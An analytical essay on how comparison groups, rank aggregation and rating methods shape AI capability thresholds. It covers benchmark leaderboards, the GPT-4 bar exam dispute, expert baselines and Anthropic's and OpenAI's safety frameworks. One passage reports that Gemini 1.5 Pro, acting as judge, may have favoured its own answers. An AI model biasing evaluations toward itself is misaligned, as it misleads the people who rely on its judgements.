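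The question remained open in late 2026. In October, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still called the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. In November, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which sudden improvements in behaviour reflect a change in how a model works.

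## What happens when the comparison group changes?

A model's percentile can cross a threshold even when the model itself stays the same. This can happen as leaderboards keep gaining new models, or when an evaluator chooses different human experts to compare the model with.

### Adding and removing models

Suppose a model called Juniper outscores 40 of the models in its pool of 50. That puts it in 10th place and at the 80th percentile.

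| Change to the pool | Juniper's rank | Juniper's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10th of 50 | 80 |
| Developers release 50 weaker models | 10th of 100 | 90 |
| One developer releases ten near-copies of the leading model | 20th of 60 | 67 |
| The site removes the 20 weakest models | 10th of 30 | 67 |
| Every model improves equally | 10th of 50 | 80 |

Anyone can make a weak model by retraining a small open-weight model, then upload it. Adding fifty weak models to the comparison group would bring Juniper under a rule that covered the top tenth of models. Weak additions would not affect a rule that covered the ten highest-ranked models, but near-copies of the leader would. Ten slightly altered versions of the leader would push Juniper and eight other models out of the top ten, though none of the nine would be any less dangerous. This could happen without bad faith, because developers often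 release several versions of one model.

The case where all models improve equally is the most worrying for safety. If they all became better at writing malicious software by the same amount, their ranks and percentiles would stay the same even though the danger had grown. Legal definitions of "frontier" that refer only to the most advanced models have a similar weakness.

A model's percentile on a real leaderboard can shift a lot when the comparison group changes. QwQ-32B ranked 253rd of 427 models on Arena's list of 22 November, which put it at the 41st percentile. If Arena removed the bottom hundred models, QwQ-32B would drop to the 23rd percentile.

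An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the comparison group, for example to the models that were public on 1 January 2026. The 90th percentile of a fixed group is always the same score on a given test. But then the evaluator might as well state the score, which is easier to check.

### Combining ranks from many benchmarks

The comparison group can also change which of two models comes out ahead. This happens when evaluators combine ranks from several benchmarks, which they may do because a benchmark with widely spread scores can dominate an average of raw scores. Some evaluators average each model's ranks. Others calculate a mean win rate, which is the share of contests a model wins when it faces every other model on every benchmark. With m models and no ties:

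mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1)

The two methods therefore always put the models in the same order. The best-known example is HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains that HELM ranked models by mean win rate over 16 core scenarios, which is a form of Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate points for every rival a voter places lower.

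Suppose two invented models, Larch and Maple, take five tests, and then a third model, Oak, joins them.

| Tests | Order before Oak joins | Order after Oak joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Larch, Maple | Larch, Maple, Oak |
| 4 and 5 | Maple, Larch | Maple, Oak, Larch |

Before Oak joins the comparison, Larch leads because it beats Maple on three of five tests. After Oak joins, Larch wins 60% of its contests (three of five against each rival) and Maple wins 70% (two of five against Larch and all five against Oak). Maple now leads, even though neither model's answers have changed and Oak, which caused the reversal, comes last with 20%.

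Average ranks in effect measure the gap between two models by counting the other models that fall between them. This result could be defended on that basis, since Oak falls between Maple and Larch on the last two tests, which suggests that Larch is well behind Maple there. But the count depends on which models developers happen to have released, so average ranks give too much weight to gaps where many models have similar scores.

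Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that adding one model to a comparison can reverse the order of two others. Using HELM's data on a high school world history test, they averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models, two places above GPT-3.5. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, one place below GPT-3.5. The paper found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. Speed and brevity are odd measures of capability, though, and an official worried about dangerous skills would leave them out.

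HELM's designers wrote in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) that they did not believe any single way of combining results could satisfy all preferences. The project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. A later HELM leaderboard, for Arabic, reports mean scores, but Gordienko and colleagues still describe mean win rate as widely used.

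### Arrow's theorem

Replacing mean win rate with a cleverer way of combining ranks would not remove every problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tests as voters. With three or more models, no method of turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can do all of the following:

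- handle every possible combination of rankings
- place one model above another whenever every test does
- stop any single test from dictating the result
- order two models using only how the tests order those two

Mean win rate fails the last condition, as Oak's arrival showed. An evaluator could satisfy that condition by comparing models two at a time and favoring the one that wins on most tests, but the results may form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM's formal logic test, again comparing models on accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. No ranking can agree with all three results. They searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

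The theorem applies only to methods that use ranks alone. If an evaluator averages raw scores, adding a new model cannot change the order of two old ones, because each model's average depends only on its own results. But the evaluator must then decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another, which requires claims about the spacing between scores that rank-based methods avoid.

### The trade-off between diversity and stability

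To measure how unstable real benchmarks are, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of models on eleven suites that use win rates. They then searched the remaining models for those that would change the ranking most if added. On more than half of the suites, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the original ranking.

This result is sometimes less serious than it sounds. Seven of the eleven suites test image generators and include only 26 models each, so the short list, the top fifth, has about five models, and half its length is two places. The search also looked for the most harmful additions, which new releases would rarely match by accident. HELM's accuracy ranking is a more serious case because its short list had 13 models.

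The researchers also examined seven suites that average raw scores. Adding new models to these suites can't change the order of the existing ones, so the researchers instead simulated random errors in the answer keys. Such errors shrink the gaps between models on a test but shouldn't change their expected order on it. The overall order can still change, because a test with smaller gaps has less effect on it.

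In both groups of suites, the overall rankings were less stable when the individual tests ranked the models more differently. The correlation between this disagreement and instability was 0.96 for the suites that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. At the extreme, if every test puts the models in the same order, adding another model cannot reverse the order of any two, so an evaluator could get perfect stability by running one test many times. Tests of different skills give the evaluator more information, but they make a single overall ranking less stable.

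Later work is somewhat more hopeful. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that must work for every conceivable set of rankings, but Gordienko and colleagues point out that real benchmarks produce only some of them. Rankings are "single-peaked", for example, if the evaluator can arrange the models along a line so that each measure's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model. Majority comparisons then give a consistent order, and adding a model does not reverse the order of two others. All 57 subjects had this pattern in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested (about 41%), so an evaluator would need to check for it before relying on it.

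Some developers may also train a model specifically for the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compared mean win rate with other ways of combining results and found that some methods were systematically more resistant to this than others, but found no general ranking of the methods. The risk was concentrated among already competitive models, because they needed to improve on relatively few tests to change the top of the table. These models are also the closest to any cut-off for the frontier.

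### What a Bradley-Terry rating fixes

A fitted Bradley-Terry rating avoids the simplest of these problems because it accounts for which opponents a model beats. In the statistical model, Juniper's chance of beating the leader depends only on their two strengths, so adding fifty weak newcomers or ten near-copies of the leader would not change the expected gap between Juniper and the leader. The ratings can also reflect general progress if one unchanged model stays on the board as a fixed point. Arena uses Mixtral 8x7B this way, so scores rise when a new generation of models is better than the last.

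These advantages depend on the assumption that one number per model explains which models beat which. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, explains that this assumption can fail because people may compare the same objects on different qualities at different times, and so prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose models A, B and C form such a cycle, and each wins 75% of its contests against the next. Their fitted ratings are equal. Now C's developer releases an exact copy of C, and all four models meet equally often. B's rating rises because it now has two opponents it usually beats, and A's falls because it now has two that usually beat it. The new ratings put B 44 points above C and 88 points above A. They predict that B will beat A 62% of the time, but A beats B 75% of the time.

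*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) used a similar example to show that adding a copy of one model makes another look falsely superior when results are averaged over all opponents. This can also happen without copies if some pairs meet more often than others. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out that in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, the Bradley-Terry model ranks rock first if rock and scissors meet most often.

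Adding Oak causes the same problem for Bradley-Terry ratings. When every pair of models meets equally often, the ratings put the models in the same order as their win rates, so they would also place Maple above Larch after Oak joined. This also weakens the common practice of checking a leaderboard by comparing the two methods. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building data dashboards, ranked eight models with both methods, got the same order, and concluded that the order was robust. If the pairs met about equally often, the two methods were almost certain to agree.

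Repeated questions can distort ratings as well. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first, possibly because it favoured its own answers. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which it did badly, and by the time they had added 250, it had fallen considerably in the Elo ranking. On a site where visitors choose the questions, a popular kind of question could unintentionally have the same effect.

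Liu and colleagues proposed a rating based on game theory that kept the same model in first place even with 500 added prompts. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, developed another that provably doesn't change when someone copies a model or a prompt. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that a method that ignores repeated tasks doesn't let evaluators give important tasks more weight. For example, a government that wanted cyberattacks to count five times as much as chess couldn't do this by repeating the cyber tests.

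It isn't clear how much these faults matter in practice. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that Elo reliably recovered the right order from limited data, despite its known failures in theory. But their artificial data favoured Elo, because they generated each task's ranking as a noisy version of a single true ranking. On real results from Atari games, a newer method based on voting theory did significantly better than Elo.

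### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When the comparison group is human, the main question is which people to include. The best-known dispute about this began on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. OpenAI put its previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th percentile. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the top-10% claim.

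GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 from multiple-choice questions and 140 from written work. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report did not explain where its percentile figure came from. An early draft by the researchers who ran the test mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-fitting chart is from Illinois in February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

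Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. Martínez recalculated the percentile against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
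| First-time test-takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The same score is either well above nearly everyone's or slightly below average, depending on the comparison group. The percentile for the written part of the exam varies most, from the 69th to the 15th, and that part is also the closest to lawyers' daily work.

Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that the fairest comparison was with first-time test-takers, or with people who had passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with lawyers (NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). This is sensible because the right group depends on the question. The February group would suit someone who wanted to know how GPT-4 compared with the people who took the exam that month, but probably few readers of OpenAI's announcement did.

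The recalculated figures also have limits. The July figures come from a single state, Illinois, whose exam was similar but not identical to the one GPT-4 took. For first-time test-takers, Martínez knew the average score but not the full distribution, and so assumed a bell curve and calculated its width from New York's pass rate. Martínez also gives GPT-4's whole-exam percentile among people who passed as 48 in one place and 45 in another. The other published figures imply about 45. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion.

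The raw score is uncertain too. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6% accuracy, against 75.7% originally. But the original researchers graded the written work themselves, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. If their scores were nine points too high, GPT-4's written work falls from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th.

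The wording of the instructions also matters. When simply asked to answer each question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With worked examples and more careful instructions, it got 79.5%. That gain moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers, because so many of them score in that range.

Changing the comparison group doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, so a score of 298 passes by 28 points whoever else sat the exam. A licensing board only needs to compare the score with the pass mark. Passing still doesn't prove that GPT-4 could practise law, since the exam covers only part of a lawyer's work.

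### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions published the Virology Capabilities Test, which is much more relevant to safety rules. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. Dozens of virologists with doctoral-level expertise helped write the questions. To get a question right, a test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

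The researchers gave each expert in the comparison group questions in their own specialities and let them use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts within their specialities.

Tailoring the questions to each expert was a good choice. A specialist in influenza may know little about growing herpesviruses, so giving everyone the same questions would have made the model's broad knowledge look like deep expertise. But because the experts took different tests, their scores can't be ranked together. A fair percentile has to compare the model with each expert on that expert's own questions.

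o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, but the 94% figure is easy to misread as near-perfect performance. A later model could double o3's accuracy and gain at most six percentile points. The percentile also doesn't measure how much a model would help an amateur, who would need to know how often its advice works in a laboratory. Developers who use expert baselines as evidence about danger therefore need the accuracy figures too.

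### Levels of AGI

The most influential attempt to build percentiles into a general scale of AI progress comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI" for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. Three of the levels are percentiles among skilled adults. If the skilled adults' scores follow a bell curve, the levels fall at these distances from the average:

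| Level | Requirement | Standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile | 0 |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | 1.28 |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2.33 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Depends on the number of people |

Level 1, Emerging, covers systems that equal or slightly surpass an unskilled person. A system must reach a level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to count as general at that level. The framework rates narrow systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general.

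Morris and colleagues make a reasonable case for this design. Earlier definitions often treated AGI as a single endpoint and left open which tasks and which people to use for comparison. Levels let people with different definitions discuss the same progress, much as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars. They also let policymakers consider different risks at different stages. For example, the researchers expect economic disruption at the Expert level and think many of the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the top two levels. The levels could therefore serve as rough capability thresholds, although the researchers did not propose a benchmark or settle what share of tasks a system must pass.

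The spacing of the levels has no special meaning. The steps from Competent to Expert and from Expert to Exceptional are unequal in both percentile points and standard deviations, and the last step has no fixed size because it depends on how many people are in the comparison group. The best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, only slightly beyond the Exceptional level, while the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. Even the 99th percentile is hard to locate, because a sample of 100 skilled adults has only about one person above it.

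The levels also depend on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues define the group as adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This definition still allows many different comparison groups. Suppose biology graduates average 50 on a laboratory test with a standard deviation of 15, and working virologists average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 70 is Expert compared with the graduates (91st percentile) but only Competent compared with the virologists (50th percentile).

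The researchers sometimes depart from their own definition. They estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 performed at the Expert level because it made better images than most people can draw. People in general are a much weaker comparison group than skilled adults, and beating most of them doesn't imply reaching the 90th percentile.

Other definitions use different comparison groups. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind introduced another framework in March 2026 (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

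A representative sample makes sense for common abilities such as reading or planning, where it captures the range of human performance. It would be a poor guide to rare and dangerous skills. Suppose one adult in a hundred in the sample had worked in a virology laboratory. A model that only just beat everyone without that experience would be at the 99th percentile of the sample, but it could still rank below everyone who had the experience.

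## Do developers' safety frameworks depend on ranks or percentiles?

Anthropic and OpenAI do not set their main safety thresholds by rank or percentile. Most of the thresholds describe what a model could do, or how much it could help someone do serious harm. But one of Anthropic's depends on how much faster its models are improving than before, which requires measuring how far apart models are in capability. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, but the same evidence could have supported a different conclusion if Anthropic had used another scale or baseline.

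### What triggers new safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI put a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Astra would still fit that description if every rival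 model could do the same. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, likewise mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework after Astra neared the Critical level. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any "frontier" run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). "Frontier" is a relative word unless OpenAI defines it otherwise. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, instead depend on whether a model is in research, in use by staff or publicly released.

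Anthropic's policy contains examples of four kinds of trigger:

| The trigger depends on | Example from Anthropic's policy | Does it need distances between models? |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | It could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon | No |
| Human experts | It could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | No |
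| Earlier models | Progress reaches "double the rate" of the past | Yes |
| Other developers' models | Anthropic delays its work while it has "a significant lead" | Yes |

The comparison with specialists is close to a rank. Suppose 100,000 people in the world have relevant training, and the specialists are the top 300. A random sample of 50 trained people would have only about a one-in-seven chance of including any specialists. A model could therefore beat everyone in the sample and still fall well short of the threshold, which is a reason to be careful with results like o3's 94th percentile on the Virology Capabilities Test.

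Anthropic does use a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023. It asks what a well-funded team could do with the new model that it could not have done with those. Suppose such a team had a 10% chance of success in 2023, and four later models raise it to 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%. Each model adds only four percentage points, but the last one puts the team sixteen points above the 2023 baseline. If Anthropic compared each model with the one before, it might never find a large increase.

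The policy's research threshold also compares models with people. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold depends on whether the work would get done, so a model's percentile among researchers on an exam isn't enough to show that the model has crossed it.

Anthropic must also publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A series of small improvements will eventually trigger this rule, provided Anthropic keeps comparing new models with the last one it analysed. But somebody has to decide how large a gap is significant, and that decision could depend on whether they use percentiles or raw scores.

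An earlier version, in effect from October 2024, used a number instead. Anthropic planned a full assessment whenever "effective compute" (training computation combined with improvements in method) had grown fourfold, or six months of improvements made after the main training had accumulated. A fourfold increase is easier to check than a "significant" one, but it doesn't show which abilities have improved.

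### Commitments that depend on competitors

Other developers' models never determine whether a model crosses one of Anthropic's four thresholds. They affect what Anthropic has promised to do afterwards.

Anthropic's strongest promise applies if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay development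 or release to do so.

Anthropic could therefore have to hold back a model one month and be free to release it the next because a competitor had caught up, even though the model would be no less dangerous. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a reasonable argument about total global risk, but the exception makes its promise to hold back models weakest when several companies have dangerous ones at once.

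A lead is also hard to measure. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models ranged from about two to eight months, even though anyone could download the model. A competitor's best model may be unreleased. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these promises apply. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, must approve the risk report.

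### Using one model to judge another

Relative scores are more common in the evidence than in the thresholds. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the automated-research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on every automated evaluation. This use of rank is sound because if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and Sonnet 5 is below Mythos 5 in the relevant abilities, Sonnet 5 is also below the threshold, whatever scale the evaluator uses.

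The argument was not enough for Claude Opus 5, whose research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5. Anthropic added that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers.

Both conclusions depend on the evidence about Mythos 5, because showing that Sonnet 5 is weaker doesn't help much if nobody knows how strong Mythos 5 is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR (2026) concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but also that the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities.

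A score in the range of a threshold can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy to separate models and its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the result and to build a better test.

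### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The hardest case is the "dramatic acceleration" part of the research threshold. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

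"Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, computation and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by nine. A year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81. An official who mistakenly doubled nine to 18 would set the bar at only 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 / log 9).

Doubling progress also takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computation still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, or three normal years' worth, to reach 81. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on its investigation of Anthropic, made a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and estimated that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so if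 labour and computation matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. A threshold at double the researchers' productivity would therefore have been reached much earlier than one at double the rate of progress.

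Anthropic tracks progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory. Anthropic fits one line to the scores of models released before a chosen date and another to the scores of later models, then divides the second slope by the first. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on the date, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card. Whether the measured rate of progress had at least doubled could therefore depend on the date chosen.

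One unusually strong model is enough to produce a range like this. By Anthropic's later figures, the index had been rising by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. If the second line runs from a model exactly on the old trend to Mythos Preview, its slope depends on the time between the two releases. A six-month gap gives 25.2 points a year, 1.9 times the old slope, and a two-month gap gives 48.4 points a year, 3.6 times the old slope.

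Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the jump to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and its staff's daily use of the model suggested that it was not close to replacing them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that unusually heavy use of computation may have caused the jump, in which case the pace could fall back. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI reduces the problem of choosing a date in its own analysis of acceleration. It tries seven curve shapes and, for one of them, uses a statistical criterion to determine whether and where the trend breaks.

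Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that progress had not doubled, but by August the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR, which saw a private version of the report, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

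METR published its own investigation on the same day in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

### Would another scale or baseline change the answer?

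Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next. The gains are 10 and 20 points, so progress has doubled. If an analyst squares the scores, the second gain is 2.3 times the first, and if the analyst takes logarithms, it is 1.75 times. All three scales put the models in the same order, but on the logarithmic scale progress hasn't doubled. The proof that a change of scale can't move a model across a threshold doesn't apply here, because Anthropic's threshold is a ratio of two gains rather than a score that officials can convert to the new scale.

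Anthropic's definition of "double" compares times, which doesn't require evenly spaced scores, but it still depends on the scale because one of those times has to be estimated. No earlier model had reached the new model's level, so the date it would have arrived at the old rate has to be extrapolated. In the example, the old trend would have taken another 2 years to get from 110 to 130 if it were a straight line in the original scores, 2.3 years if it were straight in their squares, and 1.75 years if it were straight in their logarithms. Because Anthropic's index uses item response theory, there is more reason to treat it as evenly spaced than there is for raw scores, but that does not show that progress would have followed a straight line.

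The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. A rise of 26 index points in a year is twice a past rate of 13 but only 1.6 times a past rate of 16. Anthropic's rule requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period, which guards against choosing a slow one. Mowshowitz and Cotra describe METR's baseline differently, since Cotra gives it as only the twelve months before October 2025. The result also depends on which recent models are included. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times in an earlier system card and rose to about 1.9 once it included newer, unreleased internal models.

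METR's margin of error is too wide to show whether the rate has doubled. Its interval runs from 1.3 to 3, and 2 is almost exactly in the middle on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are symmetrical on that scale, the true rate is about as likely to be below double as above it. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as met unless the evidence ruled out a doubling, which METR's interval does not. A rule that required proof would not treat the threshold as met until the bottom of the interval passed 2. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was closer to the cautious rule, because it let a model keep the weaker safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

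A measured doubling also doesn't show what caused it. If the rate of progress doubled in a year and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.4 times the old one. AI would then have raised the rate by 43%, not 100%. Anthropic would still count this as meeting the threshold if it considered 60% substantial and expected further acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November, judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its sale of shares that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerned one model. Cotra had already concluded from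 METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The index alone could not have settled this, since a reasonable change of scale, baseline or standard of proof could reverse the result. It is harder to judge how much the other evidence should reassure outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

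### Judgement and its critics

Anthropic gives practical reasons for relying on judgement. When it stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, it said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now says it can't give specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside testers have a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that measuring how useful models are for AI research was becoming more difficult. When tests become too easy this quickly, it is sensible to use several kinds of evidence, so that one bad scale is less likely to decide the outcome.

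But evidence other than test scores can also be weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

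Critics also complain that the thresholds are too loose to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz headed the discussion of automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording in April and July 2026. The July version specified that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress at its old pace by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, then AI that kept it at the old rate would be doubling the company's progress without meeting the threshold.

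Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect AI improving itself faster and faster, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. This makes sense for that purpose, though a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the revision, which counts against the suspicion that it had chosen wording it would never have to apply.

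If a model crosses the threshold, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report covering it when the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so the company has a large say in when the outside review becomes compulsory, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete report.

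## How do laws and governments decide which models count as frontier?

Anthropic could declare its own threshold met on evidence that it largely keeps private, but lawmakers need a threshold that developers and regulators can both check. Most have based it on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, use 10^26.

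The 10^26 figure is still in use, although some of the rules that contained it are not in force. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, traces the figure to the previous federal threshold and to SB 1047, a California bill. President Trump rescinded the federal order that set the threshold, and California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### What a compute threshold leaves out

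Compute thresholds avoid the distortions of ranks, percentiles and ratings. Twice as many FLOP means twice as much computation, and a model's total FLOP count stays the same no matter what other developers release.

But total training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse with time. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024, a developer could train an equally capable one in 2026 with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold.

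De Mooy adds that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and that cheap extra training can change what a finished model can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that early rules relied on the computation used in pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning has since become more important, and so has the computation a model uses while answering, which training totals don't include.

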